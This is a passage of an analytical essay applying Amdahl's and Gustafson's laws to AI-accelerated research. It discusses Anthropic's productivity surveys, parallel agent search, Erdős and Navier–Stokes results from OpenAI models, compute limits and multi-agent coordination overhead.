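Research speeds up by less than its researchers do, because it also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to serial labor uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up research by about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

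This is consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. In the April 2026 documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress, and as concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment. But this assessment can't settle the disagreement between Kwa and Rush, because an uplift of 1.6 would make research about 1.3 times as fast under the same formula, which is also well short of a doubling. Kwa can't examine the reasons for Anthropic's conclusion because the company hasn't published its method.

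That assessment is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic's employees believe. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The poll covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers come closest to an uplift on old tasks and should be little affected by Cadillac tasks. By Amdahl's formula, though, an uplift of 4 on old tasks is possible only if AI speeds up at least three-quarters of the old work. By Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would more than double the pace of research. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

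Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift is about 4. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thinks that an uplift of 40 would speed up progress by much more than two times. He guesses that an uplift of around 5 would be enough to double it, though his formula implies 3.5. Nobody has measured the relationship well enough to choose between these two figures.

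### Counting agents and code changes

Since September 2026, Anthropic has also published measures of how much of its research AI carries out. AI "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work AI leads rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked without people. It based the measure on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

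Amdahl's formula needs a share of the old work, but Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work the company does now, some of which may exist only because AI made it easier to do. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes the work a company does. Putting the 26% into the formula anyway would give a speedup of 1.35, assuming that AI-led work took no human time and people did the rest at the old speed.

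Agent counts are even harder to interpret. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform; *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) puts the number at over 30,000. With that many workers, Gustafson's formula gives an enormous speedup even if most of their time goes to serial steps. No estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's progress is close to that, including the factor of 1.9 that the outside investigators found. The count includes any agents that are waiting, repeating one another's work or doing things of little value.

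Outside AI laboratories, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed the same kind of growth in output over a longer period in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. Developers opened an average of 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase of 1.46 times to AI, based on comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI.

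The developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than the total number. But He and colleagues can't tell how many of the fixes repaired faults in new AI-written code, and they say none of their checks shows the value of the added code. If developers spent half their time coding before AI and Kwa's Cobb-Douglas reasoning applies, writing 1.46 times as much code makes their work only about 1.2 times as valuable. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

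Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, predicted both the growth in output and the limit on it in *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (Surfing Complexity, January 2026). He expects programmers to do what Gustafson saw at Sandia and use faster coding to do more work, rather than the same work with less effort. He bases this on the "law of stretched systems", which holds that people always push a system to its full capacity. The law comes from the study of how people work with complex machinery. A programmer who starts an agent will therefore use the time saved to do something else, or to start another agent.

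Hochstein uses Amdahl's law to explain what limits the number of agents. Someone has to coordinate them continuously, and he expects companies to keep adding agents until the people coordinating them become the bottleneck. This limit is stricter than the one in Amdahl's formula, because coordination work grows with every agent. Hochstein's argument also concerns only how much work gets done. A programmer can keep twenty agents busy on Cadillac tasks without reaching the coordination limit or producing much of value.

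Hochstein mentions an experiment in using agents to coordinate other agents, but he is pessimistic about it and expects to need human engineers for this work for the foreseeable future. Anthropic has since described agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, so people no longer do all the coordinating there. But the company reports that its employees' work with AI has produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

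## One named breakthrough or more results: what parallel search buys

Extra ideas help a laboratory only if some of them lead to better models. Customers pay for what a model can do, however many experiments went into it. Anyone who applies Amdahl's or Gustafson's law to AI progress must therefore decide what counts as the job, and there are at least three options.

A *named breakthrough* is one result specified in advance, such as a method that lets a model keep learning after its training ends. Its workload is fixed, as in Amdahl's law, so adding workers can only affect when the result arrives. If research is instead measured by the number of results, such as solved problems or successful experiments, more workers can take on more problems. The workload then grows, as in Gustafson's law, although the extra results may be worth less than the first ones.

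Reaching a given level of capability falls between making one named breakthrough and producing more results. Suppose a laboratory wants a model that can finish a programming task that takes a person a month. The target is fixed, as it is for a named breakthrough, but the laboratory may be able to reach it through better training data, a new way for the model to check its own work, or thirty small improvements. Extra workers can try more of these routes at once. How much they help depends on how many routes there are and whether each improvement has to wait for another.

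### Searching for one result

Suppose a breakthrough takes at least one year, because every searcher first has to learn the subject and build her tools. The search itself would then take one worker nine more years on average, for an average total of ten. Suppose also that the length of the search follows an exponential distribution, which means that her chance of success in the coming month is the same however long she has already searched. She may find the answer in her first week of searching, and there is a 37% chance that she will still be looking after nine years of searching.

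Now let N people search independently, each after her own year of preparation. At any moment, the chance that one of them is about to succeed is N times as high as for one person, so the search takes 9/N years on average:

Expected time = 1 + 9/N years

The speedup is ten years divided by this time, or 1/(0.1 + 0.9/N), which is Amdahl's formula with s = 0.1. Unlike the colleagues in the survey example, the searchers all do the same job instead of dividing the work, and the group stops when the luckiest one finishes. Ten searchers need 1.9 years on average, a hundred need about 1.09, and no number of them can finish in less than one.

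The hundred searchers use 109 years of labor to find what one person would have found with ten, because each spends a year preparing. If the laboratory has 100 such problems, it can use its people better by giving each a different one. After ten years, each has spent nine years searching and has a 63% chance of having succeeded, so the group will have solved about 63 problems. If all hundred had worked on one problem at a time, they would have solved about nine.

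But any particular problem on the list now takes ten years on average, as long as it would take a laboratory with one employee. Someone who needs problem 41 solved gains nothing from the 63 solutions if it is not among them. As a compromise, the laboratory could form ten teams of ten people, each taking one problem at a time. They would solve about 49 problems in ten years, and a team would need only 1.9 years on average for any problem it started.

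Spreading searchers across problems works only if the problems are independent. Suppose ten problems form a chain, and the year of preparation for each one is spent studying the solution to the one before. One searcher then needs 100 years on average, and N searchers need 10 + 90/N. A hundred searchers take 10.9 years, and a million take just over ten. The maximum speedup is still ten, as it was for a single problem, but no laboratory, however large, can finish the chain in less than ten years.

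Charlotte Truchet, Florian Richoux and Philippe Codognet tested this kind of calculation on real machines in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013). They studied programs that search at random until they find a correct answer, so the running time varies from run to run. From the spread of single-run times, they predicted how quickly the fastest of N runs should finish, then compared the prediction with parallel runs on three puzzle-like problems. The predicted speedups matched the measured ones very well up to about 100 processors and were off by about 20% at 256. The speedup levels off if every run takes some minimum time, but keeps rising in proportion to the number of processors if a run can succeed at any moment.

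The programs in that experiment ran independently and were certain to find an answer eventually. Researchers can share what they learn, which would make a group faster than the formula predicts, but they can also all follow the same false lead, which would make it slower. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to follow the same false lead because they have learned the same things from the same data.

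### When no copy can succeed

The most questionable assumption in the search formula is that every searcher would eventually succeed. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that its AI system can solve a problem. If the system can, the earlier times still apply, but otherwise no number of copies will help. Because there is a 70% chance that the answer never comes, the average time is meaningless, and the laboratory should instead estimate the probability of having the answer by a given date.

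One copy has a 19% chance of success within ten years. A hundred copies have almost a 30% chance within a year and a half, and then their chance stops rising. With more copies, the laboratory therefore learns sooner whether the problem is within the system's reach. If a hundred copies have found nothing after two years, the laboratory can be practically certain they never will, and can turn to building a better system.

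A laboratory that has several routes to the same capability can do much better. Suppose it has ten routes, each with a 30% chance of being workable, and needs only one to succeed. If all 100 copies take the same route, their chance of success by the end of the second year is 30%. With ten copies on each route, it is 89% by then and eventually 97%. This holds only if the routes fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten depend on something the system is bad at, such as judging which experiment is worth running, they will probably fail together, and the chance falls back towards 30%.

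If all routes were workable, 100 copies on 100 different routes would complete the first one in 1.09 years on average, the same time 100 copies would need on a single route. The formula depends only on the number of searchers who might succeed.

### When many small improvements add up

The laboratory may also reach its target by collecting improvements. Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, each as hard to find as the breakthrough above, and any 20 of them would raise the model to the desired level. One searcher would need 200 years to find 20. A hundred searchers, each looking for a different one, would find the twentieth after three years on average.

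| What the laboratory wants | 1 searcher | 100 searchers | 1,000 searchers | No limit on searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular result | 10 years | 1.09 years | 1.01 years | 1 year |
| Any 20 of 100 independent improvements | 200 years | 3.0 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| Ten results, each of which needs the previous one | 100 years | 10.9 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |

Amdahl's law still applies to the middle row, since the target is fixed and nobody can finish in less than a year. But the ceiling on the speedup is 200 rather than 10, so a hundred searchers are 67 times as fast as one, much as they would be if the laboratory were counting results. Beyond a thousand or so, extra searchers add little because the one-year minimum accounts for most of the time.

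Dependence between improvements lowers the maximum speedup. If the 20 improvements came in two chains of ten, the work would take at least ten years, and the speedup could not exceed 20. The debate over which law describes AI progress is therefore partly about how long the chains are. The minimum time per improvement also matters, and it depends on what an experiment needs besides people.

### Picking the best of many ideas

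Sometimes a laboratory can use only one of the ideas it generates. For example, it may have a hundred proposals for the basic design of its next model but only enough computing power for one full training run. Extra researchers then help by adding proposals, which tends to make the best one better. If the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

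Suppose proposals change a model's efficiency by zero on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of 100 would then improve efficiency by about 5%, and the best of 10,000 by nearly 8%, so the laboratory would do a hundred times as much work for about 50% more gain. This is stricter than Amdahl's law because each tenfold increase in the number of proposals adds less than the last, but more generous because the gain never stops rising.

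These figures assume that the laboratory can tell which proposal is best. If it has to choose using a test whose results correlate at 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain is half as large. Picking from 10,000 proposals with that test is about as good as picking from 23 with a perfect one. A laboratory in this position might gain more from better tests than from more proposals.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson asked when someone who needs a single new design should pay several teams to develop rival ones. Early estimates of a design's cost and performance are unreliable, and building a prototype makes them much more accurate. It can therefore be cheaper to take several designs through the inexpensive early stage and continue with the best than to commit at once to whichever looks best on paper.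 Nelson found parallel development most attractive when the advance sought is large and when a prototype reveals a lot and costs little compared with the whole project.

With the bell curve above, a second team raises the expected quality of the best design by 0.56 standard deviations, and a tenth raises it by only 0.05. Eventually, another prototype costs more than its likely improvement is worth. Cheap AI copies make more prototypes worth building, so a laboratory that once compared three approaches could reasonably compare three hundred. This holds only to the extent that the copies are the main expense. If each proposal needs a large experiment, the cost of experiments still limits how many are worth comparing.

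The bell curve may be wrong for research. It makes very good ideas extremely rare, so the best of a large batch is only slightly better than the best of a small one. If ideas ten times as valuable are instead only a hundred times as rare, a laboratory that generates a hundred times as many ideas can expect its best one to be about ten times as valuable. If a few ideas on the scale of the Transformer account for much of the progress in AI, this second distribution is closer to the truth, and large numbers of copies would be worth much more. The two distributions are hard to tell apart from a few hundred ordinary ideas, because they differ mainly in how rare exceptional ideas are.

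If the laboratory can combine ideas instead of choosing among them, twice as many researchers find twice as many useful ideas. Total gains then rise with the number of ideas until the good ones run out or begin to interfere with one another.

### Repeated attempts at the Erdős problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence on parallel search because attempts need no laboratory equipment and can run side by side, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If parallel copies can't solve chosen problems quickly in mathematics, they are unlikely to do so in AI research, where they must also share the machines that run experiments.

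Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists such problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. He also required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, working alone, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

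Of the five leading models tested in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, or 3%, for $218 and $247. It disproved a third statement in the same run, but that result wasn't counted because it cost $405. The benchmark's software had recorded only about half of Astra's spending because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices.

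Epoch then gave Astra more chances, with larger budgets and various changes to the setup. These attempts followed no fixed plan, and Epoch doesn't treat them as a test score, but they show what happens when many copies try the same problem:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
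| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The search formula uses the same chance of success for every problem, which does not fit these results. Of 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance, six successes in a row on problem 74 would have been practically impossible. Astra could solve some problems reliably and a few only sometimes. Most it either could not solve at all or could solve so rarely that three attempts each were far too few.

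For the problems within reach, the times roughly fit the formula. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the six solutions of problem 74 took 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours, or almost 11 hours on average. Six attempts started together would have produced the first answer after five hours, 2.2 times as fast as a single attempt on average, which implies a serial fraction of about 35% in Amdahl's formula. For problem 126, the four solutions took 8 to 17 hours, and the same calculation gives a speedup of 1.6 from four copies. There were too few attempts, and their conditions varied too much, to give a reliable serial fraction, but even for an easy problem the speedup was far from proportional to the number of copies.

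The copies also duplicated some of each other's work. After what they call a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments and the two solutions of problem 1 are essentially the same. Such duplication is one reason growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research.

The failures are harder to interpret, because three attempts are too few to show whether a problem needs a longer search or is impossible for Astra. Epoch attempted each of the 56 unsolved problems two to five times, about three on average. Of the five problems Astra solved, two were solved in only one attempt in three, and a problem with that success rate would go unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time. A few of the 56 may therefore only have needed more copies, but a hundred attempts might fail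 on most of the rest.

Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate and put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. This figure measures throughput and is a poor guide to the cost of solving a particular problem. Number 74 cost less than $300 to solve, while $10,000 spent on one of the 56 would pay for about 33 attempts at the standard limit, all of which might fail.

More spending on the same list of problems also brought fewer solutions per dollar. The official run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems. All attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. This is partly because Epoch kept attempting problems Astra had already solved, which provided information about variation but could not increase the number of problems solved.

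On 1 September, Epoch AI concluded that mathematical breakthroughs by AI were "real but still fairly uncommon". The number has risen since. Epoch AI's running record, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by the end of October, many of them in OpenAI's large release of proofs that month. OpenAI used a newer model than Astra, so the increase doesn't show that more copies of Astra would have solved those problems. It is at least as likely that they needed a better system.

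### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 "families" of results. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal) explains that a family can include a main result along with its consequences and alternative proofs, so 372 is a better count than 722. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results for about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Counting only the claimed full solutions, the success rate was about 6%.

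This is parallel labor on a growing list of jobs, as Gustafson imagined it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If so, the agents did not need to wait for one another, and the company could have doubled its results by posing twice as many problems of the same kind. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

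OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. It isn't clear whether the average includes the problems the model failed to solve. If it doesn't, and each failure cost as much as a success, each published result cost about 11 times as much, between $1,100 and $11,000. The upper end is close to Epoch's $10,000 for an Erdős problem, although the two lists differ in difficulty and the models differ in strength.

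The number of correct results is still uncertain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also repaired 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 main results, or 34%, had a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42%.

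The computer confirms that a Lean proof establishes the statement someone wrote in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about those without a Lean proof, which are more than half.

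Correct results may still be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven notable, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One expert's judgment of one field can't give a rate for the whole release. If it were typical, though, about a quarter of the published results would matter to mathematicians, and counting results would overstate the gain much as counting code does.

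Readers can't tell from the release how long a chosen problem would take, because OpenAI has published only what worked. It says the model failed to solve thousands of problems but hasn't listed them. Sutherland has asked for the list, arguing that open science requires it. Adamczewski and Bloom had made a similar complaint about earlier announcements, which they called "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI has since supplied the denominator, 4,000, but without the list readers can't compare the solved problems with the unsolved ones. They can't tell whether the unsolved 91% were much harder, or whether the model might have solved many of them with more attempts.

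It is also unclear who chose the questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer a question about it. A system that can choose its own problems can favor ones it is likely to solve. That is a sensible way to get more results, but it makes the success rate a poor guide to how well the system would do on problems that someone else needs solved.

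The most famous results also seem to have needed more than OpenAI's standard procedure. The Free Press Journal lists two exceptions: a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. If more important problems require more effort than the average of three hours, that average will mislead anyone estimating the effort a particular one needs.

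### A problem OpenAI chose partway through

In September, OpenAI had put far more labor into a single problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and a separate model then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

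OpenAI did not name the Navier–Stokes breakthrough in advance, though it looks like a named breakthrough that arrived quickly because of massive parallel labor. The company first set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, including a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the Millennium problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution to work from.

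So the search was partly sequential. The agents who succeeded started from an earlier result, and at least 50 of the 88 hours passed before that result existed, if the Euler group started at the same time as the others. Until then, extra agents on Navier–Stokes could explore the problem but could not use that result. OpenAI also combined the most useful insights from separate groups and shared them, and it switched to a further-trained version of the model during the effort. All of this probably made the group faster than 10,000 independent searchers would have been.

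One success isn't enough to tell how much the number of agents contributed. The groups differed in size, in the version of the problem they received, and in the advice they got later. OpenAI doesn't report how long 100 or 1,000 agents would have taken with the same hints. 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about two days, so a smaller group might have needed only a few more days for the larger problem, or it might never have finished.

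The token counts give a rough idea of what it cost to concentrate on one problem. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, on all the problems together. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost about $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at the same prices, which is thousands of times the estimated cost of a typical result in the October release. A laboratory that cared only about the number of results would not have spent the money this way.

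OpenAI's first plan was to try all the open Millennium problems and see which it could solve. This is an example of several routes to one goal, because the company wanted to test its model on famous problems and any of them would do. Its chance of solving at least one was therefore much higher than its chance of solving one that a mathematician had picked beforehand. Someone who picked the Riemann hypothesis on 1 September would have seen a claimed partial result about the zeta function five weeks later. The October release contained no solution to the Riemann hypothesis or to any of the four other Millennium problems that remain open.

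## Which parts of AI research stay serial, and whether they grow

Gustafson assumed that the serial part of a job doesn't grow with the job, which was nearly true of the Sandia programs. In AI research, at least four things can keep extra copies from speeding up the work: experiments whose steps must follow one another, a fixed supply of computing power, the effort of coordinating many workers, and the need for people to give direction and review results. In the search examples, one fixed year of preparation stood for all these delays. But some of them grow as a laboratory adds copies while others stay the same, and better tools can shrink most of them.

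### Experiments whose steps must follow one another

A computer trains a model in a long series of small steps. At each step, it measures the model's errors on some data and adjusts the model slightly to reduce them. Each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the thousandth step cannot run before the 999th, however many chips are available. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls this the *serial depth* of experiments in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that more computing power lets a laboratory run more such series at once, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each one.

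A laboratory can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could take only two values, light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored all the possible models.

According to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), experiments took 67% to 83% of the time when three AI coding agents carried out research projects by themselves and wrote them up as papers. An average project took Claude Code 13 hours, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. By Amdahl's formula, a project would finish only 1.2 to 1.5 times sooner if everything except the experiments took no time. This limits how soon one paper can be finished, but not how many papers the agents can write in parallel if they have enough machines.

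When experiments are very short, the agents' work can become the serial part. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test with nanochat, software for training a small chatbot, in which the number of GPUs rose from one to four while the team of agents stayed the same. The average time per experiment fell by a factor of 2.18, which corresponds to a serial fraction of about 28%. Each experiment needed only a few minutes of training, and the agents' reasoning and data handling took just as long with four GPUs as with one. Faster agents would have shortened that part.

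How long an experiment takes doesn't depend on how many AI copies a laboratory runs. If the laboratory runs many unrelated experiments, the serial part of the work therefore stays constant, as Gustafson assumed, but it grows with the number of experiments if each depends on the one before.

Better tools can shorten serial work. Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, they could test many changes in parallel instead.

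### A fixed supply of computing power

Suppose a laboratory has enough GPUs for 100 experiments a day, and each of its 100 agents needs one experiment a day. If it adds 900 agents and no GPUs, it still runs 100 experiments a day, so each agent waits ten days for its turn, and the wait grows in proportion to the number of agents. In Sun–Ni terms, the job can't grow because the new agents don't bring the GPUs it needs. They can still help by suggesting better experiments, but the benefit of choosing from a longer list rises slowly. They also need chips to run on, which the laboratory may have to take from its experiments.

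Computing power was also the main concern of the researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff and that each copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labor and enough extra computing power to run it. Its computing power for experiments would keep growing at the recent rate. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Forethought summarises their guesses as a pace of progress 2 to 20 times the normal one:

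| Researcher | Progress that would normally take... | Pace compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years takes 2; 10 years takes 4 to 5; 30 years takes 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years takes 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years takes 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years takes 0.3; 10 years takes 3 to 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years takes 1; 10 years takes 1 to 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

If these were Amdahl speedups from 900 workers, a factor of 2 would imply a serial fraction of about 50%, and a factor of 20 would imply 5%. But the scenario also makes each copy faster, and adding copies alone would presumably help less. One interviewee doubted that more researchers would lead to proportionally more projects. The work might be hard to divide, and the researchers might create work for one another, such as code review.

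"Running time" covers two limits. One interviewee described a backlog of experiments waiting for machines, which more chips would clear. But more chips may not speed up an experiment that is already running, because of its serial depth. Forethought's summary mostly treats the limit as a shortage of computing power. To the extent that the limit is serial depth, buying chips would help less than the interviewees expected.

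The researchers disagreed about how much more they could get from the same computing power through better planning. Their estimates of how much eliminating all bugs would speed up experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold, and their estimates for using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments use less computing power, but their results can mislead. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts, and Forethought thinks this group best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

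More computing power doesn't help if something else is holding the agents back. In the test of automated research, Codex repeated eight projects on eight newer GPUs instead of a single older one, with a matched budget. Its papers' scores fell by 0.24 points on average, on a scale where its biology papers scored a little under 5. These projects were small, and a leading laboratory's experiments may depend much more on computing power.

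Inefficient tools can make GPUs seem scarcer than they are. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system in which more than a thousand agent sessions at a time search for faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU for its whole request, including preparation that did not use the GPU. The developers moved some of that preparation out of the reserved period and made several other changes at the same time. Together, these changes let the same GPUs evaluate 3.6 times as many programs per hour. Like the Sandia team's quicker way of loading programs, this shrank the serial part by reorganising the work. The developers think extra agents would only have lengthened the queue, but they haven't tested this by varying the number of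 agents.

Equipment stops being a constraint if every worker has its own. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ways of training robots on its own physical robot, and the agents copied successful methods from one another. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. An AI laboratory would be in the same position only if it bought chips as fast as it added agents.

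### Coordination, and the point beyond which output falls

A fixed supply of computing power can make extra workers useless, but coordination can make them harmful. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a formula that adds this cost to Amdahl's law. The *universal scalability law* gives the output of N workers compared with that of one:

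Relative output = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ is Amdahl's serial fraction, which reflects the time workers spend queueing for something only one of them can use at a time. The new number, κ, reflects the time pairs of workers spend bringing each other up to date. N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the total time spent on these updates grows roughly with the square of the number of workers. If κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

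Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N turns the denominator into (1 − σ)/N + σ + κ(N − 1). As workers join, the first term shrinks and the last one grows. The sum is smallest, and output therefore highest, at

N* = √((1 − σ)/κ)

Beyond N*, each extra worker reduces total output. Holtman and Gunther fitted the formula to measurements of WebSphere, software that runs business websites, and found σ = 0.18 and κ = 0.00047. With these values, output peaks at about 42 simultaneous users, when the system handles 4.5 times as much work as with one. With 200 users it handles only 3.6 times as much, while Amdahl's law would predict 5.4 times. Gunther compares the effect to Brooks's law, a rule from software management that adding people to a late project makes it later.

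Enlarging the job doesn't remove the need to coordinate. Suppose that everyone in the survey example must spend six minutes with each of the others to agree on how to treat unusual answers. The group would classify the most answers with about 500 people, who would spend half their time talking. With 991 people, nobody would have time to classify anything, and with 1,024, the conversations alone would take each person 102 hours, more than the 100 available.

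The group can avoid this by reducing the number of pairs that have to talk. If people worked in groups of ten and each group made its own rules, the conversations would take each person 54 minutes, however many groups there were, but there would be some inconsistency between groups. AI copies may also need less time per conversation. Trammell notes that new copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. He expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together, but he still expects a limit.

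### Which tasks gain from a team of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the overhead of coordination among AI agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models, for a total of 260 configurations. In *independent* teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers together. In *centralised* teams, one agent assigned and checked the work. In *decentralised* teams, agents debated with one another. *Hybrid* teams combined the centralised and decentralised arrangements. Single agents and teams had the same total reasoning budget.

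| Tasks | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Research on the web | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
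| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The percentages are changes relative to the single agent's score. In finance, a centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third examined operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, arrange six blocks and craft the wall. A team of three split the task, but two members did unnecessary work, and the team's messages used up the reasoning budget. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%.

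The teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their best-supported finding. Many of their other statistical results weaken when they account for having only six sets of tasks.

Because the budgets were equal, this study shows what happens when a laboratory divides the same amount of AI labor among more agents. Amdahl and Gustafson consider a different case, in which more workers join. The study also compares success rates rather than finishing times, so a team that did no better than one agent might still have finished sooner. The independent teams look especially bad because nobody checked their answers or picked the best one, which a laboratory with a good test would do.

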